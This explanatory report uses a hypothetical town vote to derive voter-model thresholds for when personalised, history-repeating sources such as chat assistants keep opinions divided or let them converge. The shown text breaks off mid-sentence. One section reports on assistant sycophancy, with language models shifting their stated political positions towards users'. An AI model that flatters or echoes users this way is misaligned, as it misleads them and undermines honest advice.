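# Whether chatbot assistants that repeat users' past stances make opinions converge or keep them divided: voter-model thresholds and the evidence

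## The voter model, and what consensus and polarisation mean in it

The voter model describes mathematically how opinions spread when people copy one another. Everyone holds one of two opinions, and from time to time a person adopts the opinion of someone else picked at random. Clifford and Sudbury proposed it in 1973 as a model of spatial conflict. Probabilists soon took an interest, and it has become one of the most studied models of opinion change, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues recount in *Opinion dynamics* (2026), a review of the field. The model is appealing because it makes so few assumptions that the effect of adding another is easy to see.

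Suppose a town will vote on closing its main street to cars. The residents argue about it for months, and many also consult a chat assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations. A resident who asked in March for arguments in favour of closure may get an answer in May that takes her support for granted. By then her neighbours may have talked her out of it, and the assistant's answer pulls her back towards her old view. If this happens all over town, do the residents still come to agree, or do they settle into two camps, each hearing its own past opinions? This example is hypothetical, but NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters in the US midterm elections who asked AI to research their ballot and even to help decide who to vote for.

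### Copying without drift

In the voter model on a complete graph, each of N people holds opinion +1 (close the street) or −1 (keep it open), and anyone can meet anyone else with equal chance. In each update, one person picked at random adopts the opinion of another person picked at random. One unit of time is N updates, so each person reconsiders once per unit on average. The model has no right answer, and, as Redner (2018) notes in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, nobody in it has any confidence in their own view.

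The magnetisation m, a name borrowed from the physics of magnets, summarises the state of the town: it is the share of people at +1 minus the share at −1. An even split has m = 0 and full agreement has m = +1 or m = −1. Write N₊ and N₋ for the numbers in the two camps. For m to rise, the update must pick someone from the minus camp who then copies someone from the plus camp, and for m to fall it must go the other way round:

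P(m rises) = (N₋ / N) × N₊ / (N − 1)

P(m falls) = (N₊ / N) × N₋ / (N − 1)

m is equally likely to rise or fall by 2/N, so its average change is zero, whatever the current split. The larger camp has more people for others to copy, but it also has more people who can switch sides, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The drift is the average change in m per unit of time. Fluctuation is the random variation around that average, which comes from who happens to meet whom. In the plain voter model the drift is zero, so only fluctuation moves m, until it reaches +1 or −1. The process then stops, because nobody is left to bring the other opinion back. Physicists call such an end state absorbing, and any finite population eventually reaches one.

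In a group of ten where six favour closure and four oppose it, m = 0.2. The chance that the next update makes it seven to three is 4/10 × 6/9, or about 0.27. The chance of five to five is the same, and otherwise nothing changes. Because there is no drift, the average of m over many runs must stay at 0.2, yet every run ends at +1 or −1. The average can only be 0.2 if 60% of runs end with all ten in favour and 40% with all ten against. In general, if m is the starting value, the chance of ending at +1 is (1 + m)/2, which is the share of people in favour at the start.

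How long it takes is another matter. Redner's formula for the average time, with ρ for the share at +1, is

T = −N [ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)]

which gives about 6.7 updates per person for the group of ten. (The formula treats N as large; an exact count for ten people gives 5.6.) From an even split it becomes N ln 2, or roughly 0.69 N. A thousand people who each reconsider once a week would need about 693 weeks, a little over thirteen years. A million people would need more than thirteen thousand years.

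Consensus time includes the factor N because the random fluctuations are so small. Starting near an even split, m typically moves by about √(2/N) in one unit of time, or 0.045 for a thousand people and 0.0014 for a million. The distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so getting from 0 to near 1 in steps of this size takes a number of steps proportional to N. The voter model does always reach consensus, but for a population the size of a country this takes so long that the result is nearly irrelevant. Even a weak drift can overwhelm fluctuations this small, which is why adding an outside source changes so much.

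The analysis so far assumes that anyone can meet anyone, so each person in effect responds to the average of the whole population, and a single number describes the state of the town. Physicists call this a mean-field treatment. The term is used slightly more broadly in models where opinions vary continuously. In *Speaking of Opinions*, Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026) apply it to equations that track the density of opinions in a very large population instead of each individual. Redner concedes that the complete graph is "obviously unrealistic", but argues that it may be a better approximation than a grid on which people hear only from their immediate neighbours, because real social networks contain many long-range ties.

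The shape of the network affects whether a population reaches consensus and how long it takes. The time to consensus grows as N² on a line of people, as N ln N on a square grid, and as N on the complete graph. In an infinite population, agreement spreads without limit on a line or a flat grid, but both opinions survive in higher dimensions and on most complex networks. Artime, Carro and colleagues (2018) note in *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* that researchers found this counterintuitive, since they would expect long-range contact to help a population agree.

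### A source outside the population

To put an assistant into the model, De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, give each person a second thing to copy. At an update, a person copies another person with probability 1 − λ, and with probability λ copies an external source. The number λ is the source weight. With λ = 0 the source has no influence and the plain voter model returns; with λ = 0.1, one reconsideration in ten follows the source. (Their paper is about recommendation algorithms on social networks and does not mention chatbots. The mathematics is indifferent to which it is.)

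The outcome then depends on what the source puts out. In the simplest case, with probability λ a person picks +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of anyone's opinion, including their own. This is the noisy voter model. Its usual interpretation has no source, and people sometimes make up their minds for private reasons that look random from outside. Economists know essentially the same model from Kirman's work on herding among optimistic and pessimistic traders.

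Noise creates a drift. People who copy each other still leave m unchanged on average, but people who toss a coin end up, on average, at zero. Since a share λ of all updates are coin tosses, the drift per unit of time is

drift = −λm

and it always points towards an even split, more strongly the further m has strayed. With λ = 0.1 and fluctuations set aside, any lead that one opinion has gained shrinks by half in about seven updates per person.

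Consensus also stops being permanent. If all ten people in the small group favour closure and λ = 0.1, each update has a 5% chance of producing a dissenter, so unanimity lasts twenty updates on average, or two per person. What happens in the long run depends on whether fluctuation or drift is stronger. Artime and colleagues put the changeover at

λ = 2 / (N + 2)

Below this value, the population spends most of its time at or near agreement, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. Above it, m fluctuates around zero. In the paper's simulations with 2,000 people, the changeover lies at a noise level of about 0.001. A level of 0.0005 gave long stretches near unanimity with occasional reversals, and a level of 0.05 gave a steady mixture. At the changeover, every value of m was equally likely.

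The formula also gives the largest group that still spends most of its time near agreement, which is 198 people if each chooses at random once in a hundred updates. Random choice can therefore keep a large population from agreeing, even when no source repeats people's past stances to them. So a failure to agree is weak evidence of personalisation, even in the model.

In the noisy model, the totals stay balanced but nobody belongs to a side, because each person spends half their time at +1 and half at −1. De Marzo and colleagues contrast this with a source that repeats to each person the opinion that person has held most often. Above a certain group size or source weight, the population then divides into two camps, and the people in them have a lasting preference for one opinion. Here, "coexistence" means that both opinions persist in lasting camps. Distinguishing it from noise requires following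 individuals over time, because a snapshot of the vote shares is not enough.

Starnini and colleagues warn that papers on noisy voter models use "bimodal" for a population that is nearly always close to one unanimous state or the other, so that a histogram of m over time has two peaks. Survey researchers use the word to mean almost the opposite, a population split into two groups at the same moment.

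### Three things called polarisation

"Polarisation" is a more confusing term than "bimodal" because it can mean three quite different conditions, and a population can have any one of them without the others.

In papers on voter models, polarisation usually means that two camps coexist. For example, half the town wants the street closed, half wants it open, and this does not change.

Extremity is how far people's attitudes lie from the neutral point. On a scale from 0 to 10 with 5 as neutral, a town where everybody answers 10 is as extreme as possible but in perfect consensus. A town divided between 4 and 6 has two camps but hardly any extremity. Psychologists have long used "group polarization" to describe what happens when all members of a discussion group move further in the direction they already leaned. Starnini and colleagues distinguish extremity from polarisation for this reason,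 and note that the older psychological usage differs from the dominant one in political science.

Polarisation can also be affective, meaning that people feel warmth towards their own side and hostility towards the other. These feelings depend on political and social identity and need not follow the content of people's opinions. Supporters of two parties can loathe each other while wanting much the same policies, and people can disagree for years without becoming hostile.

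The voter model can represent coexistence but not extremity. Each person's opinion is either +1 or −1, so a resident who goes from mildly approving of closure to organising a march for it has the same opinion in the model as before. An assistant could make every user in town more strident without changing m. Experiments that measure how strongly people hold an attitude are evidence about extremity, and they bear on the model's predictions only if a stronger attitude makes people slower to switch sides. "Consensus", the model's version of homogenisation, means only that everyone holds the same opinion, whether or not that opinion is sensible.

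### What the loop needs

Sycophancy, stance-matching and memory make the own-history source relevant to real assistants. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or validate a user more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists the different behaviours that researchers have measured under that name, from accepting false claims to taking the user's side in a personal quarrel. Stance-matching is a form of sycophancy in which the assistant's expressed position shifts towards the user's. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that most of 13 language models shifted in this way when the user stated a political view, though one, Kimi-K2.5, moved against it. Memory can give an assistant access to the user's past stances. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a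 user's earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, although it does not retain every detail, according to the company's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

None of these properties is yet the source in the model. The loop can run in the town with the disputed street only if three things are true at once.

1. The assistant repeats a past stance. Its answer in May has to lean towards what the resident thought in March, even if she has since changed her mind. An assistant that merely agrees with her present opinion gives her nothing to switch to.
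2. The user adopts what the assistant repeats. In the model a person who consults the source always copies it, whereas a real resident can read the answer and shrug.
3. This happens often enough to compete with other people's influence. The source weight λ is a share, so it depends on how often she talks the matter over with neighbours, and how readily she gives way to them, as much as on anything the assistant does. How large a λ is enough depends in turn on the size of the group.

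If any one of these three fails, the own-history source is the wrong model of the assistant. Even if assistants flatter people, that does not necessarily push people further apart. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed decisions with a chatbot across 30 tasks, and their choices converged. Experts were asked separately what such conversations would do to people's choices if the chatbot was sycophantic, and more than four in five expected the choices to diverge.

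## A source that repeats each person's own past majority opinion

In the town with the disputed street, the assistant's answer to a resident in May depends on what she thought in March. De Marzo and colleagues build this dependence into the voter model by giving each person a running score. Person i's score, nᵢ, starts at zero. Each time she updates, it goes up by 1 if her opinion afterwards is +1 (close the street) and down by 1 if it is −1 (keep it open). A resident with a score of 3 has ended three more updates in favour of closure than against it, and old updates count as much as recent ones.

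The score moves at every update, including the many in which she copies somebody who already agrees with her. It moves the same way whether she copies a neighbour or the source. If copying the source returns her to supporting closure, her score rises, and the source becomes more likely to give that opinion next time.

### The update rule

For a person with score n, the source puts out +1 with probability

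P(n) = cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ)

and −1 otherwise. The constant c sets how quickly the source settles on an opinion. Each update that ends at +1 multiplies the odds of hearing +1 from the source by c, and each update that ends at −1 divides them by c. With c = 1 the odds stay even whatever the person's history, and the model becomes the noisy voter model again. With c = 2, a score of 3 gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. With c = 100, a single update is enough for 99%. For very large c the source just repeats whichever opinion the person has held more often, and tosses a coin only when the score is exactly zero.

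The source weight λ works as before, and a share (1 + m)/2 of the population is at +1, so a person's chance of coming out of an update at +1 is

(1 − λ)(1 + m)/2 + λP(n)

Suppose 60% of the town is against closure (m = −0.2), λ = 0.1 and c = 2. A resident with a score of 3 ends up favouring closure with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.89, or about 0.45. Without the source, the probability would be 0.40.

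This formula doesn't include her present opinion. People in the voter model have no inertia, so a person's current opinion affects her next one only through the score.

### Why the population splits

The derivation is simplest when c is large. At each update the score changes by +1 or −1, so its average change is the chance of coming out at +1 minus the chance of coming out at −1. Copying other people contributes (1 − λ)m to this. The source contributes +λ if the score is already positive and −λ if it is negative. The average change per update is therefore

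v₊ = m(1 − λ) + λ for people with positive scores

v₋ = m(1 − λ) − λ for people with negative scores

The town starts with random opinions and m close to zero. Positive scores then climb by about λ per update and negative scores fall by about λ. On top of this steady movement, chance encounters push every score about, and after t updates they have typically moved it by √t. With λ = 0.1, four updates produce a steady movement of 0.4 and a random one of 2. At this stage a resident with a score of +1 can easily be at −1 soon afterwards, and it means little to say which camp she belongs to. After a hundred updates, both movements are about 10. From then on the steady part wins, and a chart of everyone's scores has two humps that move apart. In general the changeover comes when λt = √t, which gives the splitting time

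t_c = 1/λ²

in updates per person. De Marzo and colleagues get the same result from the variance of the scores, which they find to be t + λ²t², and their simulations at weights between 0.1 and 0.3 show the humps separating at about this time.

Disagreement may still be temporary after opinions split, because both humps can be moving in the same direction. Suppose λ = 0.1 and 60% of the town favours closure, so m = 0.2. A resident with a long record of opposing closure hears her old view from the source in one update out of ten. In the other nine, she copies a random neighbour, who has a 60% chance of favouring closure. Her score changes by an average of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.08 per update. A score of −20 would reach zero after about 250 updates, and the source would then start pushing her towards closure too. If only 54% of the town favours closure, her score instead falls by an average of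 0.028 per update, so her record of opposition keeps growing.

The dividing line is where v₋ = 0, which is the critical magnetisation

m_c = λ / (1 − λ)

When m is below the threshold, each camp's scores keep growing in its own direction. When m is above it, the larger camp slowly wears down the smaller camp's records, and the town reaches consensus. At λ = 0.1 the threshold is m = 0.111, a split of 55.6% to 44.4%. At λ = 1/2 the threshold reaches 1, so no majority is large enough to convert a person whose record favors the other opinion.

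Camps that survive this stage become very stable. In an evenly split town with λ = 0.1, scores in the closure camp average about +100 after a thousand updates, with a spread of about 32. Fewer than one member in a thousand would then have a score below zero. The probability of crossing over falls roughly exponentially with time.

### The critical size

Whether the town agrees now depends on how far m has strayed from zero by the time the scores split. This is the one step in the argument that De Marzo and colleagues do not derive. They found in simulations that, before the split, m grows approximately as

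m(t) ≈ ξt/√N

where ξ is a random number between about −1 and +1 that differs from run to run. At the splitting time, a run with ξ near 1 has therefore reached m ≈ 1/(λ²√N). Setting this equal to the critical magnetisation gives

1/(λ²√N) = λ/(1 − λ)

and solving for N gives the critical size

N_c = (1 − λ)²/λ⁶ for λ below 1/2

For larger weights, the town can reach consensus only if m gets all the way to 1 before the scores split. The condition is then 1/(λ²√N) = 1, and

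N_c = 1/λ⁴ for λ of 1/2 or more

Both formulas give 16 at λ = 1/2. At λ = 1 nobody copies anybody else, and the critical size is 1, as expected.

| Source weight λ | Splitting time (updates per person) | Share the larger camp needs to win over the rest | Critical size N_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 52.6% | about 58 million |
| 0.1 | 100 | 55.6% | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 62.5% | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 71.4% | about 670 |
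| 0.5 | 4 | 100% | 16 |

Because of the sixth power, N_c is extremely sensitive to the source weight λ. Halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises N_c 81-fold. Measuring λ to within a factor of two therefore gives the critical size only to within a factor of 70 or 80, even if the model is exactly right.

The critical sizes are also much larger than in the noisy voter model, where a weight of 0.1 keeps any group of more than 18 people from spending most of its time near agreement. A source of the same weight that repeats people's own past opinions still allows consensus among hundreds of thousands of people. Unlike coin tosses, people's past opinions were partly copied from one another, so they tend to lean the same way.

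To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues ran the model a thousand times for each combination of population size and weight, with c = 100 and five weights from 0.25 to 0.55. For each weight, the share of runs that reached consensus fell around the predicted size. The drop is gradual because a run in which ξ happens to be small can stay divided even when the population is well below N_c.

The predicted sizes for those five weights range from 11 to about 2,300 people. The first three rows of the table, the ones relevant to towns and countries, are extrapolations. The linear growth of m has to hold for 16 updates per person at λ = 0.25, but for 400 at λ = 0.05.

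All these sizes assume that the population starts evenly divided and that nobody has a record yet. A town that starts with 60% in favour and λ = 0.1 is past the critical magnetisation, so it should move towards consensus whatever its size. A lasting split of 60 to 40 is possible only if λ is at least 0.17, and one of 70 to 30 only if λ is at least 0.29. In ten thousand runs with 1,000 people and λ = 0.35, the populations that stayed divided all had m between −0.54 and +0.54, as the formula requires. De Marzo and colleagues suggest looking for this limit on m in real communities choosing between two options. The limit is probably a better prediction to test than N_c, since it does not rely on the growth law taken from simulations.

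### A source that learns slowly

The thresholds change a great deal if the source needs a lot of history before it strongly favors one opinion, which happens when c = 1 + δ with δ small. For δ = 0.01, a person who holds +1 for a hundred consecutive updates raises the source's probability of giving +1 from 50% to only 73%.

For roughly the first 2/δ updates, 200 in this example, the source is close to a coin toss and m fluctuates around zero. The population's average score then drifts to one side, growing exponentially at rate δ/2, and m follows it. Meanwhile, individual scores spread further apart. The source clearly favors one opinion for a person only when her score is around 1/δ in either direction, here 100. If the average reaches that size first, nearly everyone's score has the same sign and the population quickly agrees. If the spread reaches it first, some people have strongly positive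 scores and others strongly negative ones, so two camps can form.

The time the average needs is

T = (1/δ) ln(N/2δ)

and the time the spread needs is

T* = (1/λδ) ln(1 + λ/δ)

Only T depends on the number of people. In a larger population the chance imbalance at the start is smaller, so the average takes longer to grow, and beyond some size the spread wins. Setting the two times equal gives that size as

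N* = 2δ(1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ)

For λ of 1/2 or more this is the critical size itself. For smaller weights the true value is higher, because a large enough majority can still convert people whose scores have started out on the other side. De Marzo and colleagues give lower bounds for this case, and the simpler of them is

N_c > [(1 − λ)²/λ²] (δ/2)(1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ)

With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.3 this comes to about 2,500 people, where a source with very large c gives 670. At λ = 0.2 it is about 330,000 instead of 10,000. At λ = 0.1 it is over ten billion, more than the population of the world, instead of 810,000. The camps would also take about 2,400 updates per person to form, or 46 years at one a week. (Simulations with c = 1.01 agreed reasonably well with the theory at weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, so the last two figures are again extrapolations.)

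The model's prediction therefore depends on how much evidence an assistant needs before treating a view as settled, as well as on how often people follow it (λ). For the same λ, the model can predict lasting camps in a mid-sized city if the assistant needs only a single remark, but consensus if it needs years of evidence.

### Below the threshold, agreement comes sooner

In groups below the critical size, a source that keeps pulling people back to their old opinions speeds up agreement. De Marzo and colleagues show ten runs with 500 people for each of several weights λ. With no source, consensus from an even split takes about 350 updates per person on average, and the plot of the runs extends to 800. With λ = 0.1 and c = 2, the runs reach consensus within the 150 updates plotted. At λ = 0.3 some runs stay divided, and at higher weights all of them do.

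The explanation lies in the drift. Let h be the share of people with positive scores minus the share with negative scores. When c is large,

drift ≈ λ(h − m)

so the source pulls current opinion towards the balance of past records. Suppose that closure gets slightly ahead by chance. People who copy their neighbours then come out in favour a little more often than against, and while scores are still close to zero it takes very little to tip one from negative to positive. The balance of records then shifts further than m has, and the source pulls m after it. In this way an accidental lead feeds itself until it passes m_c or the scores split.

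The difference is much greater for larger groups. Without a source, a hundred thousand people would need about 69,000 updates each to reach consensus. With λ = 0.1, this group is still well below the critical size, and by the model's estimates a typical run should reach consensus after a few hundred updates per person.

Voter models with other kinds of memory behave similarly. In *Decelerating microdynamics can accelerate macrodynamics in the voter model*, Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2007) made people less willing to change their minds the longer they had held an opinion, and found that a moderate amount of this reluctance could greatly shorten the time to consensus. Their simpler model in *Slower is faster* (2009) had only two levels of reluctance: none for a person who had just switched, and a fixed amount for everybody else. There too, more reluctance led to faster agreement over part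 of the range. When they gave everyone the same reluctance regardless of history, consensus only took longer. The speedup therefore depends on some people becoming more settled than others because of what they thought before.

A source that repeats each person's own past majority opinion can speed up agreement in a small group and, at the same weight, keep a large population divided. Convergence in a small group of chatbot users is therefore no evidence against the chatbot acting as such a source.

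### Above the threshold, the camps can be faint

"Two polarised camps" suggests people who have made up their minds. In the model, how firmly they hold to a side depends on λ, and at low weights it is hardly at all. Take an evenly split population above the critical size, with a source that always repeats the person's favoured opinion. She copies the source with probability λ. Otherwise she copies a random person, who holds her favoured opinion half the time. She therefore holds it herself with probability

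λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2

At λ = 0.05, a member of the closure camp supports closure 52.5% of the time and opposes it 47.5% of the time. Her current opinion doesn't affect her next one, so she changes her mind at almost half of her updates. She supports closure 65% of the time at λ = 0.3 and 75% at λ = 0.5. Reaching 90% would require λ = 0.8.

De Marzo and colleagues measure this with the "self-overlap". They square each person's average opinion, then average the squares over the population. In an evenly split population, the result is zero if everyone is switching at random and λ² if there are lasting camps. At λ = 0.05 the overlap is only 0.0025, so the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice. If a survey asked 1,000 residents for their opinion twice, several months apart, 500 would be expected to give the same answer both times under random switching, and 501 with lasting camps at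 λ = 0.05. It would take around 400 separate observations of a particular resident to identify her camp with any confidence, for the same reason that the camps need 400 updates to separate.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the members of the two clusters as people whose opinions "tend to remain fixed". That is fair for the weights they simulated but misleading for small ones. Once N_c is crossed, the population no longer converges and each person keeps a permanent lean. That lean can be so weak that her neighbours wouldn't notice she holds one opinion more often than the other.

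### More than two opinions

Few real disputes have only two sides. The residents might prefer to close the street at weekends, to close it to everything but buses, or to close a different street. *Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) extends the model to M opinions. The source counts how often the person has held each opinion and, when c is large, repeats the most frequent one.

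As before, random copying makes some opinions more popular than others, and after a while each person's record has a clear favourite. If by then the most popular opinion leads the average one by more than a share λ/(1 − λ) of the population, it takes over. Otherwise, several opinions survive, though very small camps may still disappear.

The result is easier to state as a threshold weight, λ_c, above which a population of a given size stays divided. When M is much smaller than the cube root of N, it is

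λ_c ≈ 2(M⁵N)^(−1/8)

For a million people and 20 opinions, this gives a threshold of about 0.055. Having more opinions makes agreement harder, and quadrupling their number lowers the threshold by a factor of about 2.4. When M is much larger than the cube root of N but still much smaller than N, the formula becomes λ_c ≈ 1.3(NM²)^(−1/5). In every case the threshold goes to zero as the population grows, so in an infinite population any source weight above zero prevents consensus.

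The simulations match the predicted exponents better than the predicted numerical factors. With 20 opinions, the first formula fits well in large populations. With 200, the threshold falls with N at the predicted rate, but its value differs from the prediction. When everybody starts with a different opinion (M = N), the theory gets the rate wrong as well, and Iannelli and colleagues leave that case unresolved.

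The new formula differs slightly from the old one. Solving N_c = (1 − λ)²/λ⁶ for small λ shows that the threshold weight in the two-opinion model falls as N^(−1/6), while in the model with a few opinions it falls as N^(−1/8). The difference comes from the growth of the early lead, the step that rests on simulation. The lead grows in proportion to t/√N in the two-opinion paper, but Iannelli and colleagues find that it grows as t^(3/2)/√N. The splitting time is proportional to 1/λ² in both models, so the lead at the split scales as 1/(λ²√N) with two opinions and 1/(λ³√N) with a few. Setting each equal to λ, which is nearly the critical magnetisation when λ is small, gives the two exponents.

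The difference between an exponent of one sixth and one of one eighth matters when the formula is extended from simulated groups to whole countries. If the faster growth also holds for two opinions, and the simulations have fixed N_c correctly at λ = 0.25, the critical size at λ = 0.05 would be about 1.4 billion people, 25 times the 58 million in the table. For a million people and two opinions, the two-opinion formula gives a threshold weight of 0.097. The many-opinion formula gives 0.23, though its approximations assume a large M and it was never meant for this case. The thresholds are best treated as scaling estimates, which show that N_c rises very steeply as λ falls but are too rough to establish whether a particular country is above or below the critical size. If the linear growth law is wrong at small weights, it most likely makes N_c too small, since a lead that reinforces itself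 should grow faster over time.

### What the model takes for granted

These formulas assume a complete graph, and De Marzo and colleagues leave other networks as an open question. The drift formula gives some idea of what to expect, because its m is the balance of opinion among the people a resident copies. If she talks mostly to neighbours who share her view, a town-wide majority does little to erode her record, and camps could probably last in populations well below N_c.

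The model also gives everyone the same λ, whereas in reality some residents would consult an assistant daily and others never. If each person had her own λ, the same formula implies that she would give way only when m exceeded her λ/(1 − λ). Those who follow the source at half of their updates or more would therefore never give way once their records had formed, even if all their neighbours held the opposite opinion. A town of light users with a few heavy ones could come very close to consensus without reaching it.

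The score never fades, so an opinion from ten years ago counts as much as yesterday's. *Ordering dynamics in the voter model with aging* (Peralta, Khalil and Toral, 2019) studies a different model, in which a person's memory resets with each change of mind. Because the score never fades, records only get harder to reverse, which is why the camps are permanent. The score also covers every update, including those in which the resident was talking to a neighbour, whereas a real assistant has access only to the opinions that reach it.

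The two opinions are also equally attractive in the model. Nobody finds out that the closed street is more pleasant or that the shops have lost customers, and no argument is better than any other. If experience favoured one side, it would push all the scores in the same direction, and the source would have to overcome that as well as the influence of other people.

Finally, each person's source uses only that person's history. Many recommendation systems instead use collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar histories have chosen, and Iannelli and colleagues name this as the natural next case. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues analysed it in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*. They found that users can end up in consensus, in separate groups that each concentrate on a single item (polarisation), or in a disordered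 state with no such groups. In a region on the border between disorder and polarisation, the recommendations are really personalised but no filter bubbles form. The model also reproduced the behaviour of listeners on the music site last.fm.

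## Sources that give everyone the same signal: past majorities, polls and committed agents

Suppose the assistant in the town with the disputed street tells everyone whichever opinion most of the town has held so far, and keeps no record of individual residents. Even if residents consult it just as often as before, there is no longer a critical size N_c, and the town reaches consensus however large it is.

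### Repeating the majority

Let M stand for the source's output. It is +1 if supporters of closure have outnumbered opponents over the town's history so far, and −1 if it is the other way round. A resident who copies another person (probability 1 − λ) comes out with an opinion that averages m. A resident who copies the source (probability λ) comes out with M. Everyone reconsiders once per unit of time on average, so m changes by (1 − λ)m + λM − m, which gives

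dm/dt = λ(M − m)

This is a calculation made for this report, not a published result, though De Marzo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the special case where nearly everyone's record has the same sign.

If M = +1, the distance between m and full agreement shrinks by a share λ per unit of time. From an even split, the number of people still opposed after t updates each is (N/2)e^(−λt), and this falls to a single person at

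t ≈ ln(N/2) / λ

For a million people and λ = 0.05, that is about 260 updates per person, though chance usually removes the last few dissenters a little sooner. Without a source, the same population would need about 690,000. With the source, the time grows with the logarithm of the population, so a town a thousand times larger needs only about 140 more updates per person. At λ = 0.2, a source that repeats people's own histories keeps a city of a million divided, while one that repeats the majority brings it to consensus in about 66 updates per person. The consensus is permanent, because once everyone supports closure, neither the residents nor the source can supply the other opinion.

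The side that leads early almost always wins. If a million people start with random opinions, one side typically has about a thousand more members than the other. The source then moves m by about 0.05 in the first unit of time, while chance moves it by only about 0.0014, so the trailing side is very unlikely to catch up. In a large town with a majority source, an opinion that starts with 51% support wins nearly every time, compared with 51% of the time in the plain voter model.

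In a group of ten, chance moves m by about 0.45 per unit of time. An early lead is then a poor predictor of which opinion wins, and M itself may change sign several times. The group still reaches consensus, but the formula for the time this takes does not apply.

### Reporting the split in proportion

If the source instead reports the current split, say 54% in favour, and the residents who consult it respond in proportion, then 54% of them end up in favour. Their new opinions average m, just as if each had copied a random neighbour. The drift is λ(m − m) = 0, so the town again follows the plain voter model.

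The two sources differ only in that one reports "54% favour closure" and the other rounds this up to "the town favours closure". If everyone who sees the 54% figure does the same rounding and sides with the majority, an accurate, proportional report has the same effect as a source that repeats the majority. The outcome therefore depends on both what the source copies and how people respond to it.

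Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking co-existence*, study a voter model in which a person adopts an opinion at a rate proportional to the q-th power of the share of people who hold it. At q = 1 this is the ordinary voter model. At q = 2, an opinion held by 10% of people accounts for only about 1% of the two opinions' combined adoption rate, and a large population moves to consensus. At q = 0.5 it accounts for 25%, and the population moves towards an even split.

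Proportional copying (an exponent of 1) is the boundary between these two behaviours, so small departures from it matter a great deal. Kitching and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. The psychologist Bibb Latané reported exponents of about 0.24 and 0.46 for the influence of groups of different sizes, while studies of how languages gain and lose speakers suggested 1.31.

### Polls that arrive late

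An opinion poll is a proportional source with a delay. Kononovicius, Astrauskas and colleagues (2024) modelled this in *Delayed interactions in the noisy voter model through the periodic polling mechanism*. They started with the noisy voter model, in which people sometimes change their minds for private reasons, and replaced all direct copying with copying from polls. A poll takes place every τ units of time, and its result comes out only when the next poll begins, so the latest result people have is between one and two polling periods old.

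Let X be the number of people now in favour and A the number in favour in the last published poll. The rates at which the town gains and loses a supporter are

gain: (N − X)(ε₁ + A)

loss: X(ε₀ + N − A)

The constants ε₁ and ε₀ set how often people move towards and away from closure for private reasons. In the paper's main example, N is 1,000 and both constants are 2, so about four reconsiderations in a thousand are private and the rest follow the poll.

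When polls are very frequent, the delay has no noticeable effect. Over a long time the number of supporters follows a Beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses when the coin's bias is itself random. Its two shape parameters are ε₁ and ε₀, and the larger they are, the narrower the distribution. (The ordinary noisy voter model has the same distribution, and Kononovicius and colleagues note that it fits parties' vote shares in various elections quite well.)

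When polls are far apart, the distribution is still approximately Beta-binomial, but both its parameters double. The paper describes this as halving the variance, which is accurate when the private rates are large. In the main example, the variance falls to five ninths of its former value, and the standard deviation of the share in favour falls from about 22 percentage points to 17.

The narrowing occurs because the published figure stays fixed between polls. When people copy each other continuously, one resident's chance switch changes what the next is likely to copy, so chance switches build on each other. Between polls, everyone responds separately to the same number, and the chance switches partly cancel. According to the formulas, each complete round of copying from a poll adds half as much random variance as a round of continuous copying, while private changes of mind pull the town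 back towards its long-run average just as strongly.

The delay in publication can also make published opinion swing back and forth from poll to poll. When polling periods are long, each poll depends on the poll before last and hardly at all on the last one. The odd-numbered and even-numbered polls therefore become two nearly independent series, and one may happen to run high while the other runs low.

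At intermediate polling periods, both of the last two polls influence the next, and the spread shrinks further. In the main example, it is narrowest when people reconsider about three times between polls, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. When Kononovicius and colleagues ran the model with immediate publication, the spread still narrowed at long periods, but the further narrowing at intermediate periods disappeared. They therefore attribute the long-period narrowing to periodic polling and the intermediate-period narrowing to the delay in publication.

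None of this divides the town into lasting supporters and opponents, because everybody responds to the same number with the same probabilities. A late poll does make near-unanimity rarer, by holding the overall split closer to its long-run average.

### When people copy only those like themselves

In the models so far, anyone who consults a source may copy it, but in Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture, two people who have nothing in common never influence each other. People live on a square grid, and each has F cultural features, such as language or religion, with q possible traits for each feature. At each step, a person meets one of four neighbours, and they interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, the person adopts the neighbour's trait for one feature on which they differ.

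*Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2007) added a medium whose trait for each feature is the most common one in the population at that moment. With probability B, a person consults the medium instead of a neighbour, and the same similarity rule applies. The grid was 50 by 50 with five features, and each result is an average over 50 runs.

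Without a medium repeating the majority, the grid settled into a single culture if each feature had fewer than about 25 traits, and into many cultures if it had more. With ten traits, a very weak medium (B = 0.0005) left the single culture intact, but a strong one (B = 0.6) broke it up. With 30 traits, where the grid would have been divided anyway, the very weak medium reduced the number of separate cultures, and stronger ones raised it again.

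The rule about similarity explains both effects. Some people start with no trait in common with the medium and cannot learn from it until a neighbour passes on one of its traits. A weak medium leaves time for this, and it also disturbs neighbourhoods that would otherwise have frozen into separate cultures. Under a strong medium, everyone who already resembles it quickly adopts the rest of its traits and so has less in common with the people who don't. Because most encounters are with the medium, neighbours seldom get the chance to pass its traits on to those people.

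A simpler case shows how many people are out of reach. Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, used a medium with a fixed random message, for which the share of people who have nothing in common with it at the start is

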